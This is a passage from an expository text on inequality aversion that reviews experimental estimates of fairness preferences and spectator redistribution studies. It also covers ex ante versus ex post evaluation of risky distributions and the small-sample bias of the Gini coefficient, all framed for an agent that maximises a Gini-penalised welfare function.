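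The type of experiment matters much more. In strategic games, where a person's payoff also depends on what others do, α averages about 0.83 and β about 0.23. When one person chooses between allocations, the averages are 0.24 and 0.37. The sum α + β is therefore 1.06 in games and 0.61 in individual choices. *Social Preferences*, a review by Fehr and Charness (2024), cites figures from a slightly larger version of the dataset that put the sum in games at 0.94. So the evidence doesn't settle whether the sum exceeds 1 in games, but the sum is well below 1 in individual choices.

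The α estimated from games is probably high partly because responders are punishing unkindness. In an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, proposers could keep 8 units and offer 2. Responders rejected this offer in 44% of cases when the proposer could have offered 5 instead, but in only 18% when the proposer had no alternative. Rejecting 2 out of 10 requires an α above 1/3, so the share of people above that value appears to be 44% or 18% depending on an option the proposer didn't take. Estimates from individual choices are therefore the better guide for an agent that divides goods among people who aren't bargaining with each other.

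### Students and the general population

Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used college students. Nunnari and Pozzi find no difference between students and others in the average α or β, but only four of their 42 studies used a representative sample. Larger samples show a big difference in the share of people of each type.

Kerschbamer's Equality Equivalence Test sorts people by whether they want another person to have more or less, when they are behind that person and when they are ahead. Altruists want the other to have more in both cases, and spiteful people want the other to have less. Inequality-averse people want the other to have less when they are behind and more when they are ahead. Fehr and Charness collect the results, some of which are below. The rows don't quite add up to 100% because some people fit none of the types.

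| Sample | People | Altruistic | Inequality-averse | Spiteful | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Austria | 92 | 34% | 12% | 3% | 49% |
| Students, Germany | 280 | 29% | 9% | 2% | 58% |
| General population, Denmark | 885 | 47% | 23% | 9% | 20% |
| General population, US | 1,000 | 28% | 42% | 8% | 17% |
| General population, Germany | 2,794 | 13% | 65% | 14% | 5% |

Across the student samples in the review, 7% to 12% of participants are inequality-averse, compared with 23% to 68% in the general population. The test classifies people by the direction of their preference, not its strength, so even someone with a tiny α and a tiny β counts as inequality-averse.

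Three other large studies used an algorithm to find the groups instead of defining them in advance. It found the same three in each sample: altruistic, inequality-averse and mostly selfish. The inequality-averse group was always the largest, with 37% of 3,691 Danes in a 2020 study, 51% of 816 people in one Swiss sample, and 46% of 916 people in another, published in 2024. The Danish share is well above the 23% in the table, so the exact shares depend on the method. But with every method, inequality aversion is far more common outside universities than inside them.

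### Efficiency and the worst-off

A preference for equal outcomes often leads to the same choice as a preference for helping the poorest person. Experimenters separate the two preferences by offering choices in which they conflict.

Suppose two people would each get 400, and one of them can raise the other's payoff to 750 at no cost. Anyone with an α above zero would refuse, because they would fall behind. In Charness and Rabin's experiments with about 220 undergraduates, 69% chose to raise the other's payoff. Fehr and Charness point out that a selfish person might also do this, since it costs nothing. But selfishness doesn't explain why about half were willing to give up 25 so that the other person would get 750. Charness and Rabin concluded that a wish to reduce inequality is not a good explanation for why people lower others' payoffs.

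Engelmann and Strobel reached a similar view in 2004, after experiments with about 380 students of economics and business. They found that subjects consistently wanted to increase the group's total payoff, while inequality aversion mattered only where it coincided with helping the worst-off. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt replied in 2006 that economists are unusual, and showed that people from other fields give equality considerably more weight relative to total payoff.

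The later surveys strengthen this reply. Both sets of experiments used students, the group in which inequality aversion is rarest. In the German sample, 65% of people would rather someone ahead of them had less, at least when the price is low enough. The experiments still show that no single motive describes everyone, and that efficiency and concern for the worst-off are common motives among educated young people.

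### One person in several games

If α and β describe a person, they should predict what that person does in other games. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann tested this in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences* (2011). They measured each participant's α with an ultimatum game and β with a modified dictator game, and found averages of 1.18 and 0.47. The same people also played a public-goods game and a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first. The model predicted the group's behaviour fairly well but individuals' behaviour much less well.

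This can happen because a prediction about a group only has to get the proportions right. If the model predicts that 40% of people will cooperate and 40% do, the prediction looks perfect. But if cooperation were unrelated to β, only 16% of people would both have a high enough β and cooperate.

Hashidate cites work by Hedegaard, Kerschbamer, Müller and Tyran as evidence that people's preferences over payoffs stay the same across games and over time. When researchers repeated the Equality Equivalence Test in the German panel two years later, 68% of people were inequality-averse, compared with 65% before. This suggests that the population's preferences are stable, but individuals could still have changed type. People may have stable preferences over allocations, while α, as measured by rejected offers, also reflects other motives that vary from game to game.

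Blanco, Engelmann and Normann also found no correlation between a person's α and β, and several other studies have had the same result. This undermines Fehr and Schmidt's prediction that 61% of groups in a public-goods game would contain enough people to enforce cooperation, because it was based on the assumption that the two weights rise together. If the weights were unrelated, fewer than a quarter of groups would have enough enforcers under the same distributions of α and β.

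### The dispute over how Fehr and Schmidt fitted the model

The economists Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked criticised how Fehr and Schmidt fitted their model in *Experimental Economics: Where Next?* (2010). They argued that the ultimatum data don't determine the distribution of α and β, which left Fehr and Schmidt free to pick values that suited the other games. They also objected that later papers on contracts used a different distribution, in which 60% of people are selfish and 40% are strongly averse to inequity.

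The first objection is easy to check for β. Fehr and Schmidt gave 40% of people a β of 0.6 because those people offer half in the ultimatum game. But anyone with a β above 0.5 offers half, so 0.55 or 0.9 would have fitted equally well. In the public-goods game with punishment, though, an enforcer needs a β of at least 0.6. If Fehr and Schmidt had chosen 0.55, no group would have contained an enforcer, and the predicted 61% would have fallen to zero.

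Fehr and Schmidt rejected the criticism in a reply published the same year. In their view, the 1999 numbers were a rough check on whether one distribution could be consistent with behaviour in several games, not a precise estimate, and the later distribution was a simplification. Their defence is reasonable for the market game with competing proposers, where the exact values of α and β don't matter. It is weaker for the punishment game, because the prediction there depends on a number that couldn't be derived from the ultimatum data. Anyone who needs values for α and β today can use estimates from people's choices instead of the 1999 distribution.

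### Judging without a stake

An agent that maximises μ(1 − κG) ranks outcomes for a whole group, so evidence about people who judge from the outside bears on it more directly than evidence about envy. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked participants to act as a manager who picks one drink for two guests. The participants could see how much each guest would enjoy each drink. One example had these options:

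| Drink | Guests' utilities | Total | Lowest | Gap | μ(1 − G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 4 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 5 and 8 | 13 | 5 | 3 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 4 and 11 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 5.75 |
| 4 | 2 and 12 | 14 | 2 | 10 | 4.5 |

A manager who follows maximin picks drink 2, and one who wants the highest total picks drink 3. A manager who only wants to minimize the gap picks drink 1, and one who wants to make a single guest as happy as possible picks drink 4. Over many such decisions, maximin described participants' choices best, though the total and the gap also had some influence. Participants favoured the highest total more when told they were players themselves.

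This doesn't rule out a Gini term, because the measure of inequality aversion that Gates and colleagues tested ignores the total. It selects drink 1 although both guests would prefer drink 2. The function μ(1 − κG) selects drink 3 if κ is below 1 and drink 2 if κ is between 1 and 2. With two people and κ equal to 2, the richer person has no weight and the function is the same as maximin. Choices that fit maximin in a group of two therefore also fit a Gini term with a high κ. An experiment with four guests could distinguish maximin from a Gini term, because κ cannot exceed 4/3 in a group of four without violating the Pareto principle, and at that value the second-poorest guest still has a third of the weight.

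Other researchers ask people to choose between imaginary societies. In *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?* (2005), Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman used such choices to estimate how much income people would give up to live in a more equal society. Women and left-wing voters would give up more than others. The paper's model allowed welfare to fall when someone with a high income gets more, as it does under μ(1 − κG) when κ is high enough.

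A 2025 survey of 300 people, representative of the UK population, used life satisfaction instead of income. Most participants were more averse to inequality in society's life satisfaction than to risk in their own, and their political views made no difference. They also tended to give more weight to an extra point of satisfaction for people who had little of it, so the weight depended on levels, as in Atkinson's function, rather than on ranks, as in G.

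Choices between imaginary societies don't affect anyone's payoff, so participants might give whatever answer sounds virtuous. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, found that high stakes did not significantly change the fairness preferences they measured, so this worry may be exaggerated. Most of their respondents took positions between strict equality and accepting every inequality.

### What spectators will pay for equality

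In an impartial-spectator experiment, a person makes choices that affect other real people but not themselves. Two online workers complete a task, one earns $6 and the other nothing, and a spectator decides whether to redistribute the money.

These experiments use a Gini coefficient to measure the inequality that spectators leave in place. The reported values can exceed 0.5, so they must be G′, the version without self-pairs. For two people, G′ is the gap divided by the total, so it is 1 for a pair with $6 and $0 and 1/3 for a pair with $4 and $2.

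When redistribution is free, an agent that maximises μ(1 − κG) gives each worker $3, whatever its κ. An experimenter can therefore learn about κ only if redistribution reduces the total. In one treatment, a lottery picks the worker who earns the $6, and for every $2 the spectator takes from that worker, the other receives only $1. Splitting the money equally then leaves each worker with $2 and loses a third of the total. The agent chooses the equal split if κ is above 2/3, or above 1/3 if κ multiplies G′ instead of G.

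Many people in the general population seem to be above that threshold. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which losing half of each transfer had no significant effect on the inequality that American spectators left in place, and only a weakly significant effect in Norway. In a later experiment in 60 countries, this cost raised G′ by 5 percentage points on average. Most people who want equality when it is free apparently still want it at this cost.

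In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment with future business leaders, 271 MBA students at Cornell University, and got a different result. The same cost raised G′ by 0.21. These students also left more inequality in place when redistribution was free. After a coin flip, they chose a G′ of 0.43 on average, compared with 0.29 in four representative US samples. The winner therefore received an average of about $4.30 among the MBA students and $3.90 in the representative samples.

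Many of the students took some money from the winner, but not enough to make the payoffs equal. In a pair, an agent with a Gini term would either equalise the payoffs completely or do nothing, because each dollar transferred reduces its penalty by the same amount until the payoffs are equal.

### Inequality that people have earned

In another treatment, the $6 goes to the more productive worker instead of the winner of a lottery. The payoffs are the same, so an agent with a Gini term makes the same choice, but people generally don't. The average G′ in the four US samples rises from 0.29 to 0.57 when earnings depend on performance, and among the MBA students from 0.43 to 0.61. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found that Americans accept more inequality than Norwegians in identical situations, but performance made a large difference in both countries.

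*Fairness Across the World* (2025), by Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, reports the largest experiment of this kind, with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. On average, G′ was 26 percentage points higher when the money went to the more productive worker than when luck decided who got it. In Canada, Australia and Portugal the difference was between 50 and 60 points. In India and China it was close to zero, because spectators there already left most of the inequality in place when it came from luck.

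The researchers divide spectators into three groups by comparing their choices across treatments. Egalitarians equalise payoffs even when one worker performed better. Libertarians leave the inequality alone even when it came from a lottery. Meritocrats accept it only if it reflects performance. According to Fehr and Charness, almost 75% of people in India and China are libertarians by this measure, compared with 10% to 15% in Canada, Australia and Norway, where nearly half are meritocrats. Egalitarians make up between 20% and 30% in most countries. Only their choices match those of an agent with a Gini term, so in most of the world such an agent would disagree with the majority about whether to equalise payoffs that differ because of luck or performance.

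National differences also appear when the workers are children. In an experiment described in *Fair or Unfair?*, an article from the Norwegian School of Economics, two children did the same task but only one was paid. In Norway, 62% of adults divided the money equally between the children, compared with 19% in Shanghai.

People with a stake in the outcome also differ in whether they respect earned income. Jakiela let participants in the US and rural Kenya take money that another person had either won by rolling a die or earned by working. American students took a smaller share of earned money than of die winnings, while the Kenyan villagers took a slightly larger share.

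An impartial spectator gives up nothing, so these experiments can also make fairness look more important than it is in daily life. Fehr and Charness report that people who are selfish in ordinary dictator games stay selfish when others have earned the money. Among inequality-averse people, 60% gave more to the better performer and 40% always chose equal payoffs. For altruists, the split was 70% to 30%. So people whose choices fit the Fehr–Schmidt model when the experimenter provides the money often accept inequality when someone has earned it.

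### Measuring unfairness instead of inequality

A utility function can take effort into account if it compares each payoff with a fair share instead of with other payoffs. Cappelen and co-authors tested this idea in 2007 by having participants invest money at a randomly assigned return of either 2 or 4 and then divide the proceeds in pairs.

Suppose one person invests 25 at a return of 4 and another invests 100 at a return of 2. They produce 100 and 200, or 300 in total. A strict egalitarian thinks each should get 150. A libertarian thinks each should keep what they produced. Someone who rewards investment but not luck divides the total in proportion to investment, giving them 60 and 240. In the model, people lose utility according to the square of the difference between their payoff and the share they consider fair.

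An inequality penalty can work similarly if it applies to the differences between actual and fair payoffs. Those differences sum to zero when people divide a fixed total, so G is undefined for them, but an agent could still subtract κMD/2 from the mean payoff.

The agent would then need to know how much each person contributed, and its designer would have to choose a standard of fairness. In the 2007 experiment, 43.5% of participants were strict egalitarians, 38.1% rewarded investment but not luck, and 18.4% were libertarians. In a later sample of Norwegian and German students, 22.5% were strict egalitarians, 42.5% rewarded investment but not luck, and 35% were libertarians.

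Even people who agree on rewarding effort may disagree about what counts as effort. Someone who expects discrimination has less reason to work hard, because the reward will be smaller. In several recent experiments, most participants rewarded workers for what they had actually done, even after learning that the disadvantaged workers would have done much more with equal opportunities.

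## Inequality aversion when outcomes are uncertain

Suppose two people want an indivisible prize worth 10, and an agent tosses a coin to decide who gets it. After the toss, one person has 10 and the other has nothing, so the Gini coefficient G is 0.5 and μ(1 − G) is 2.5. Giving the prize to either person without a toss has the same value. Before the toss, however, each person's expected payoff is 5. If G is calculated from these expected payoffs, it is 0, and μ(1 − G) is 5.

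*Ex ante* inequality is inequality in people's expected payoffs, and *ex post* inequality is inequality in their actual payoffs once the outcome is known. An ex ante agent applies its utility function to the expected payoffs, while an ex post agent applies it to the payoffs in each possible outcome and averages the results.

The difference between ex ante and ex post evaluation can reverse a policy decision. In *Unequal Uncertainties and Uncertain Inequalities*, Gajdos and Maurin (2004) imagine a government deciding whether to allow international trade. Without trade, everyone earns $1,000 a month. With trade, half the population still earns $1,000, and the other half earns $1,500 if foreign demand is strong and $600 if it is weak. If strong and weak demand are equally likely, the two halves have expected wages of $1,000 and $1,050 under trade. This makes μ(1 − G) equal to 1,012.5, compared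 with 1,000 without trade, so an ex ante agent allows trade. An ex post agent calculates 1,125 for strong demand and 700 for weak demand, which average 912.5, so it forbids trade.

### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

Economists usually assume that a rational agent maximises expected utility, meaning it ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average utility of their outcomes. Such an agent obeys the independence axiom. If A is at least as good as B, then a coin toss between A and a third outcome C is at least as good as a coin toss between B and C.

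In 1955, John Harsanyi proved that a planner who maximises expected utility and applies the Pareto principle to people's expected utilities must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of those utilities. Such a planner cannot be averse to inequality in utilities.

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 with a case that Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, describes as a choice between giving a prize to Ann and tossing a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob gets it. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. But if it is equally good for either of them to win, independence implies that the toss is exactly as good as giving Ann the prize whichever way the coin lands.

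The objection applies to more than sums of utilities. An agent that averages μ(1 − G) over the possible outcomes is averse to inequality and still values both options at 2.5. The first three rows below adapt an example from Ben Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler's paper *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* (1997):

| Option | Heads | Tails | Ex ante value | Ex post value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
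| Both win or both lose | (10, 10) | (0, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| Fair coin | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | 5 | 2.5 |
| Named winner | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 each | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

An ex ante agent is indifferent between the first and second options, and an ex post agent is indifferent between the second and third. Many people would rank the three in the order shown.

### What each view costs

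The last row shows a more serious problem for both. The ex ante agent prefers the fair coin to 4 each, although it knows it will value the result at only 2.5 however the coin lands. Fleurbaey gives the example of a change in climate that will help either the high latitudes or the low ones at the other's expense. An ex ante egalitarian has to call the change harmless if nobody's expected payoff falls, even if the result is sure to be much worse than no change.

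The ex ante agent also has trouble sticking to the result of the coin toss. Once the coin has landed in Ann's favour, expected payoffs are (10, 0), with a value of 2.5, while a second toss would be worth 5. So the agent tosses again, and by the same reasoning it never hands over the prize. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal replied that the agent can let its decisions depend on the past and compute expected payoffs only at a relevant time, so that one toss is enough. However, somebody has to choose the relevant time, and the agent has to remember who has already had a chance.

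John Broome prefers to keep independence and redescribe the outcomes, so that losing a fair draw is a different outcome from never having been considered. If a fair chance is worth 1 unit to each person, the coin leads to (11, 1) or (1, 11), and μ(1 − G) is 3.5 instead of 2.5. This gives the right answer in Diamond's example, but the numbers no longer measure only what people receive. The designer also has to assign a value to fair treatment before calculating any inequality.

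The ex post agent avoids the endless tossing but overrules people about their own prospects. It chooses 4 each over the fair coin, although the coin gives Ann and Bob an expected payoff of 5 each and both prefer it if they care only about expected payoffs. Fleurbaey defends this choice on the grounds that one of them is certain to lose and would have chosen the 4 had they known, so their agreement depends on ignorance. He counts Adler and Sanchirico among the supporters of the ex post view. In *Inequality and Uncertainty* (2006), they call this a neglected problem for anyone who judges policies only by people's well-being. According to *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty* (2015), researchers since Harsanyi have hesitated between an ex ante approach that relaxes rationality and an ex post approach that violates the Pareto principle.

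### Fudenberg and Levine's impossibility results

The conflict also arises for an agent with a stake of its own, a case Fudenberg and Levine (2010) study in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* using only fair coin tosses. Suppose I prefer (8, 5), where I get 8 and you get 5, to (7, 7). Now suppose a coin toss gives me 1,000 and you nothing if it lands heads, and I have to choose in advance between (8, 5) and (7, 7) for tails. I might choose (7, 7) to make up for your getting nothing on heads. Independence rules out this switch, since the heads outcome is the same whatever I choose. So the Fehr–Schmidt, ERC and Charness–Rabin models can't express any concern for ex ante fairness if the agent maximises expected utility.

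Applying the Fehr–Schmidt function to expected payoffs instead does allow for ex ante fairness, but an agent with this utility function doesn't care whether we win together or at each other's expense. Fudenberg and Levine's other result concerns an agent who does care. Suppose I prefer a toss in which we both win or both lose to one in which exactly one of us wins. This preference conflicts with correlation invariance, the condition that my ranking of gambles over my own payoff doesn't depend on which side of the coin pays you. If you win on heads, I prefer to win on heads too. If you win on tails instead, correlation invariance means that I must still prefer to win on heads, so I now want exactly one of us to win. That contradicts my original preference, as long as I don't care about heads and tails as such.

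An agent that minds ex post inequality therefore can't assess even a private gamble without knowing what happens to other people. Take a Fehr–Schmidt agent with α = 1 and β = 0.6, whose partner will get 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent can take a sure 4, which gives it an expected utility of −0.2, or an even chance of 10 or nothing on the same coin toss. It should accept the gamble if heads pays the 10, which gives an expected utility of 5, but refuse if tails does, which gives −3.

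Ismail and Peeters (2023), in *Social preferences and expected utility*, found a narrow way around the conflict between independence and ex ante fairness. They compare a player's utility in a game with her utility when she faces the same monetary payoffs alone. In their example, Alice loses 1 unit of utility if her expected payoff differs from Bob's. Two strategies give her selfish utilities of 5 and 15, and randomising equally between them equalises the expected payoffs. Her choices in the game fit expected utility only if randomising is worth 9 to her when she is alone, instead of the average of 10, so that her dislike of randomising exactly cancels her taste for fairness. If her selfish preferences also satisfy expected utility, the conflict remains.

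### Saito's mixture of the two views

An agent that cares about both kinds of inequality can take a weighted average. Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, gives axioms for the utility function

V = ω × U(expected payoffs) + (1 − ω) × expected U(payoffs)

where U is the Fehr–Schmidt function and ω, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the ex ante view. The key axiom is dominance. If one gamble is at least as good as another when judged by its expected payoffs, and also when judged by its outcomes on average, then it is at least as good overall. Saito also weakens independence, which has to hold only when the agent mixes gambles with an outcome that gives everyone the same payoff. Such a mixture can't change who expects more than whom.

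Saito illustrates the model with two brothers who love football. One finds a single ticket to the Super Bowl and can either go secretly or tell his brother and toss a coin. If the ticket is worth 1, going secretly has a utility of 1 − β. The toss is worth 1/2 on the ex ante view and (1 − α − β)/2 on the ex post view. He should toss the coin if

ω > (1 + α − β)/(α + β)

With α = 1 and β = 0.6, ω has to be above 0.875. The right-hand side is below 1 only if β is above one half, so the model predicts that only people who would split money equally as dictators will share their chances equally. Someone with β at the meta-analysis average of 0.33 goes to the game alone, however much weight he puts on equal opportunity.

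Saito's result extends to other utility functions if they are concave and behave linearly when mixed with equal payoffs. The function μ(1 − κG) meets both conditions. With κ = 1 and ω = 0.5, the four options in the table are worth 5, 3.75, 2.5 and 4, so the first three are now in the intuitive order. Gajdos and Maurin use more general axioms and similarly show that the value of an uncertain distribution must lie strictly between its ex ante and ex post values whenever those differ, though it need not be a fixed weighted average of them. *An inequality measure for stochastic allocations* (Chew and Sagi, 2012) extends the generalised Gini functions with one extra parameter for how people's payoffs vary together. The resulting measure can also favour both fair lotteries and a shared fate.

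Fleurbaey objects that mixtures combine the drawbacks of both views, and the example supports this. At ω = 0.8 the agent values the fair coin at 4.5 and prefers it to 4 each, although it values either result at 2.5. At ω = 0.5 it refuses the coin, although both people want it. At any ω above zero it wants a second toss after the first. A mixture reasonably describes someone who cares about both kinds of equality, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between them.

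### Fleurbaey's ex post approach

Fleurbaey keeps the ex post view and tries to limit how often it overrules people. The main axiom is that one option is better than another if it leads to a better outcome whatever happens. This axiom is also called dominance, but it differs from Saito's. Fleurbaey adds a weak Pareto condition for equal risks. When everyone is sure to end up with the same payoff as everyone else, the agent should follow their expected payoffs, because the group is then like a single person taking a risk.

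A prioritarian who adds up square roots fails this condition. Suppose two people can either have 4 each or take a coin toss that gives both of them 9 or both nothing. Each expects 4.5 from the toss, and they end up equal either way. But the sum of square roots is 4 for the sure thing and averages 3 for the toss, so the prioritarian chooses the sure thing, which imposes extra caution on the two people without reducing inequality.

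The two axioms and the ordinary Pareto principle for riskless outcomes together allow only one kind of rule. For each possible outcome, the agent finds the payoff that would be just as good if everyone received it, and then it averages these payoffs over the outcomes. The value of μ(1 − κG) is such a payoff (3.75 for (2, 4, 6, 8) with κ = 1), so an agent that averages it over outcomes follows Fleurbaey's rule.

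Another of Fleurbaey's results favours the Gini form more directly. It assumes that the agent must respect people's expected payoffs, even when those payoffs are unequal, whenever the risk can't change anyone's rank. Only the generalised Gini functions with positive weights satisfy this requirement together with dominance, continuity and equal treatment of persons, because rank weights stay fixed as long as the ranking does. If the person with 8 faces equal chances of 7 and 10 and remains the richest either way, the agent counts the gamble as a gain of half a unit at the richest person's weight. Atkinson's function would also penalise the spread between 7 and 10.

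However, the agent still rejects some gambles that everyone wants. It also violates separability, since a payoff that no option affects can change which gamble is best, and it places no value on the fair chance that Diamond's coin gives people. Fleurbaey sets this last objection aside by assuming, as Broome suggests, that people's utilities already include the value of a fair chance, and leaves a more explicit treatment to future work.

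Because the agent evaluates each outcome as a whole, it cares whether people's risks are correlated. Fleurbaey considers a hazard that threatens two people, each of whom dies with probability one half. If survival is worth 10 and death 0, the average of μ(1 − G) is 2.5 when exactly one of them will die, 3.75 when their risks are independent, and 5 when either both die or neither does. Fleurbaey finds it intuitive that a hazard certain to kill somebody is the worst of these. Ranking a hazard that may kill everyone as the best is less intuitive, but Fleurbaey attributes this reaction to an illusion about avoiding catastrophes. Someone who thinks that losing everybody is especially bad won't be persuaded, and an agent with this rule would need a separate term to reflect that view.

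### Do people value fair lotteries?

Experimenters test for ex ante fairness by letting people share chances instead of money. Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni, whose results Saito reports, gave 60 people a choice between receiving one euro, donating it to the Red Cross, and letting a fair random draw decide. A quarter chose the draw. Ordinary altruism explains this only if they liked the two outcomes equally, because an expected-utility agent who preferred one outcome would choose it. A single decision can't rule out such indifference.

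In earlier experiments, participants set the probabilities of two outcomes, one better for them and one better for their partner. At least a third gave some probability to the outcome that was worse for them. In *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences*, Feldman and López Vargas (2023) say they think these experiments used too few choices to measure how common this is, so they had each participant make 28 such decisions. Between 50% and 60% consistently tried to make the chances fairer.

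The same participants also minded ex post inequality. They divided money between two investments, each paying out in one of two equally likely states. In one version the partner always received the same payment as the participant, and in the other the partner received what the participant would have got in the opposite state. The participant's own risks were the same in both versions, but people chose the completely safe option over 50% more often in the second. Earlier studies disagreed about this. Some found no link between risk-taking and concern for others, and Rohde and Rohde found that people preferred independent risks across society to correlated ones.

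Most people in the 2023 experiment therefore seem to hold neither pure view, which supports some mixture of the two, but not necessarily Saito's. In Saito's model, a higher ω means less weight on ex post inequality, so people who care more about fair chances should tolerate more risk. Feldman and López Vargas found no evidence of this. In their own model, people compare each person's whole range of possible payoffs, not just the expected payoffs, and the two concerns can vary independently.

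### Not knowing what others have

An agent can face the same calculation without a lottery if it doesn't know other people's payoffs. Suppose I have 5 and you have either 0 or 10, with equal odds. Our expected payoffs are equal, but the actual gap is certain to be 5. I lose 5β if I am ahead and 5α if I am behind, so the expected Fehr–Schmidt penalty is 2.5(α + β).

With α = 1 and β = 0.6, the penalty is 4, which reduces my expected utility from 5 to 1. I should therefore be willing to give up one unit to guarantee that we both get 4, but an agent that relied on expected payoffs would refuse.

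The error always goes in this direction because the penalty is convex. Gaps above and below my payoff both add to it, so they don't cancel out. By Jensen's inequality, the average penalty is at least as large as the penalty computed from expected payoffs. The Gini penalty κμG is convex too. In the same example, it is 1.25κ whether you have 0 or 10, but zero when computed from expected payoffs. With the bare coefficient G, the error can go either way when the total is uncertain. If two people have either (10, 0) or (0.1, 0.1) with equal odds, the average G is 0.25, but G computed from their expected payoffs is 0.49. An agent that maximises μ − λG using expected payoffs can therefore overstate the penalty as well as understate it.

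Using expected payoffs, as the ex ante view does, isn't an error if a coin toss has yet to decide what you get, because you then have a real chance of 10. Saito uses this case to measure ω, by asking which equal payoff would be as good as the gamble. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, the answer is 5 − 4(1 − ω), so someone who answers 3 has an ω of 0.5. But if you already have either 0 or 10 and I don't know which, my ignorance gives you no opportunity. The distinction isn't always sharp, and Fleurbaey thinks that what we call risk is mostly ignorance of facts that are already settled.

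Expected payoffs do give the right answer when the uncertainty can't change the ranking. If I have 5 and you have either 6 or 10 with equal probability, the expected gap is 3 and so is the gap between our expected payoffs. For a Fehr–Schmidt agent, only the order between itself and each other person has to be fixed, while the Gini penalty requires the whole ranking to be fixed. Otherwise, the error can be large even when the agent is certain how much inequality there is. An agent that knows that four people have 2, 4, 6 and 8, but has no idea who has which, expects each of them to have 5. It would calculate a G of 0 from those expected payoffs, although G is 0.25 under every possible assignment.

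To avoid the error, the agent needs probabilities for other people's payoffs, which it might estimate from a sample or learn by observing them. A Gini agent also needs to know how those people's payoffs are correlated with each other, which a Fehr–Schmidt agent does not. Suppose the agent has 5 and two other people each have 0 or 10 with equal odds. The expected Fehr–Schmidt penalty is 2.5(α + β) whether the two always get the same payoff or always get opposite payoffs. The Gini penalty, μG, is 1.11 if they get the same payoff and 2.22 if they get opposite ones.

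## Estimating the Gini coefficient from incomplete data

An agent rarely observes everyone's payoff. It may see only a small sample, a table of income brackets or its neighbours' payoffs. Replacing the missing payoffs with their expected values tends to understate the inequality penalty. How accurately other methods can estimate the penalty depends on which payoffs are missing and how the agent's utility function uses the Gini coefficient G.

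### Small samples

Suppose four people have payoffs of (2, 4, 6, 8), and an agent can observe only two of them, picked at random. There are six possible pairs. G′ is the Gini coefficient calculated without comparing anyone with themselves.

| People observed | Gap | Mean | G | G′ | Lower payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 2 and 6 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2 |
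| 2 and 8 | 6 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2 |
| 4 and 6 | 2 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 4 and 8 | 4 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 6 and 8 | 2 | 7 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 6 |
| Average of the six | 3.33 | 5 | 0.176 | 0.352 | 3.33 |
| True value for the group | 3.33 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 3.33 |

The sample G is too low on average, mainly because self-pairs make up half of the ordered pairs in a sample of two but only a quarter in the group of four. In *The Small-Sample Bias of the Gini Coefficient*, Deltas (2003) found the same downward bias for three common income distributions and argued that it is far more general. The bias matters most when an agent compares groups of different sizes, since the smaller group will look more equal than it is. Using the adjusted coefficient and accounting for market characteristics, Deltas found that large and small shipping cartels had the same mix of relative firm sizes.

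Multiplying by n/(n − 1) removes the self-pairs, but the result, G′, can still be too high or too low. In the table, it is slightly too high. For a pair, G′ is the gap divided by the total. The true value of 0.333 is the average gap divided by the average total, so pairs with larger totals count for more. A plain average of the six ratios weights every pair equally, which raises the average here because the poorer pairs tend to have higher ratios. With samples of three, the average G′ is 0.340, so the error shrinks quickly as the sample grows.

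The bias disappears if the ratio is unrelated to the total, as it is for the gamma distribution, a right-skewed curve that researchers sometimes fit to incomes. The proof in *Expectations of some ratio-type estimators under the gamma distribution* (2025) relies on the fact that, for two independent draws from this distribution, the total is unrelated to each draw's share of it. Few groups meet this condition. According to *Bias in Gini coefficient estimation for gamma mixture populations* (2025), even mixing gamma populations of different shapes brings the bias back. Vila and Saulo (2025), in *On the bias of the Gini estimator*, show that G′ is also biased for Poisson and geometric distributions, which describe counts such as the number of items each person receives. They then subtracted an estimate of the bias. In 10,000 simulated samples for each Poisson case, this brought the average estimate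 closer to the true value but hardly changed the typical size of the errors.

The average gap has no such bias. Its mean over the six pairs is 3.33, the same as for the whole group, and random samples of any size from two up also match the group's figure on average. An agent that maximises μ(1 − κG′) can therefore estimate it without bias by subtracting κ/2 times the sample's average gap from the sample mean. With κ at 1, the agent can simply pick two people at random and record the lower payoff, which here averages 3.33, the true value of μ(1 − G′).

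If the agent knows the group's mean from another source, such as a company's payroll and headcount, it can get an unbiased estimate of G′ by dividing the average gap by twice that mean. The estimate is unbiased because only the numerator comes from the sample. An agent that maximises μ − λG without knowing the mean has to divide one estimate by another.

Fehr–Schmidt utilities are as easy to estimate as the average gap, because they also add up gaps without dividing by a mean. If the person with 6 has α = 1 and β = 0.6 and sees one other randomly chosen member of the group, they estimate their utility as 3.6, 4.8 or 4. These estimates average 4.13, their actual utility.

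### Missing extremes

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value in nearly every sample. Suppose 999 people have 1 unit each and one person has 999, so that G′ is 0.50 and the average gap is about 2. A random sample of 50 people leaves out the rich person 95% of the time, and the agent then estimates both as 0. In the other 5% of samples, G′ is 0.95 and the average gap is about 40. The sample average gap is unbiased, since 5% of 40 is 2, but every sample gives either 0 or about 40. The sample G′ is biased, since its average over all samples is only 0.05, compared with the true value of 0.50.

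An agent that chooses among many groups by looking for the lowest estimated inequality will favour those whose richest members happened to be missing from its samples.

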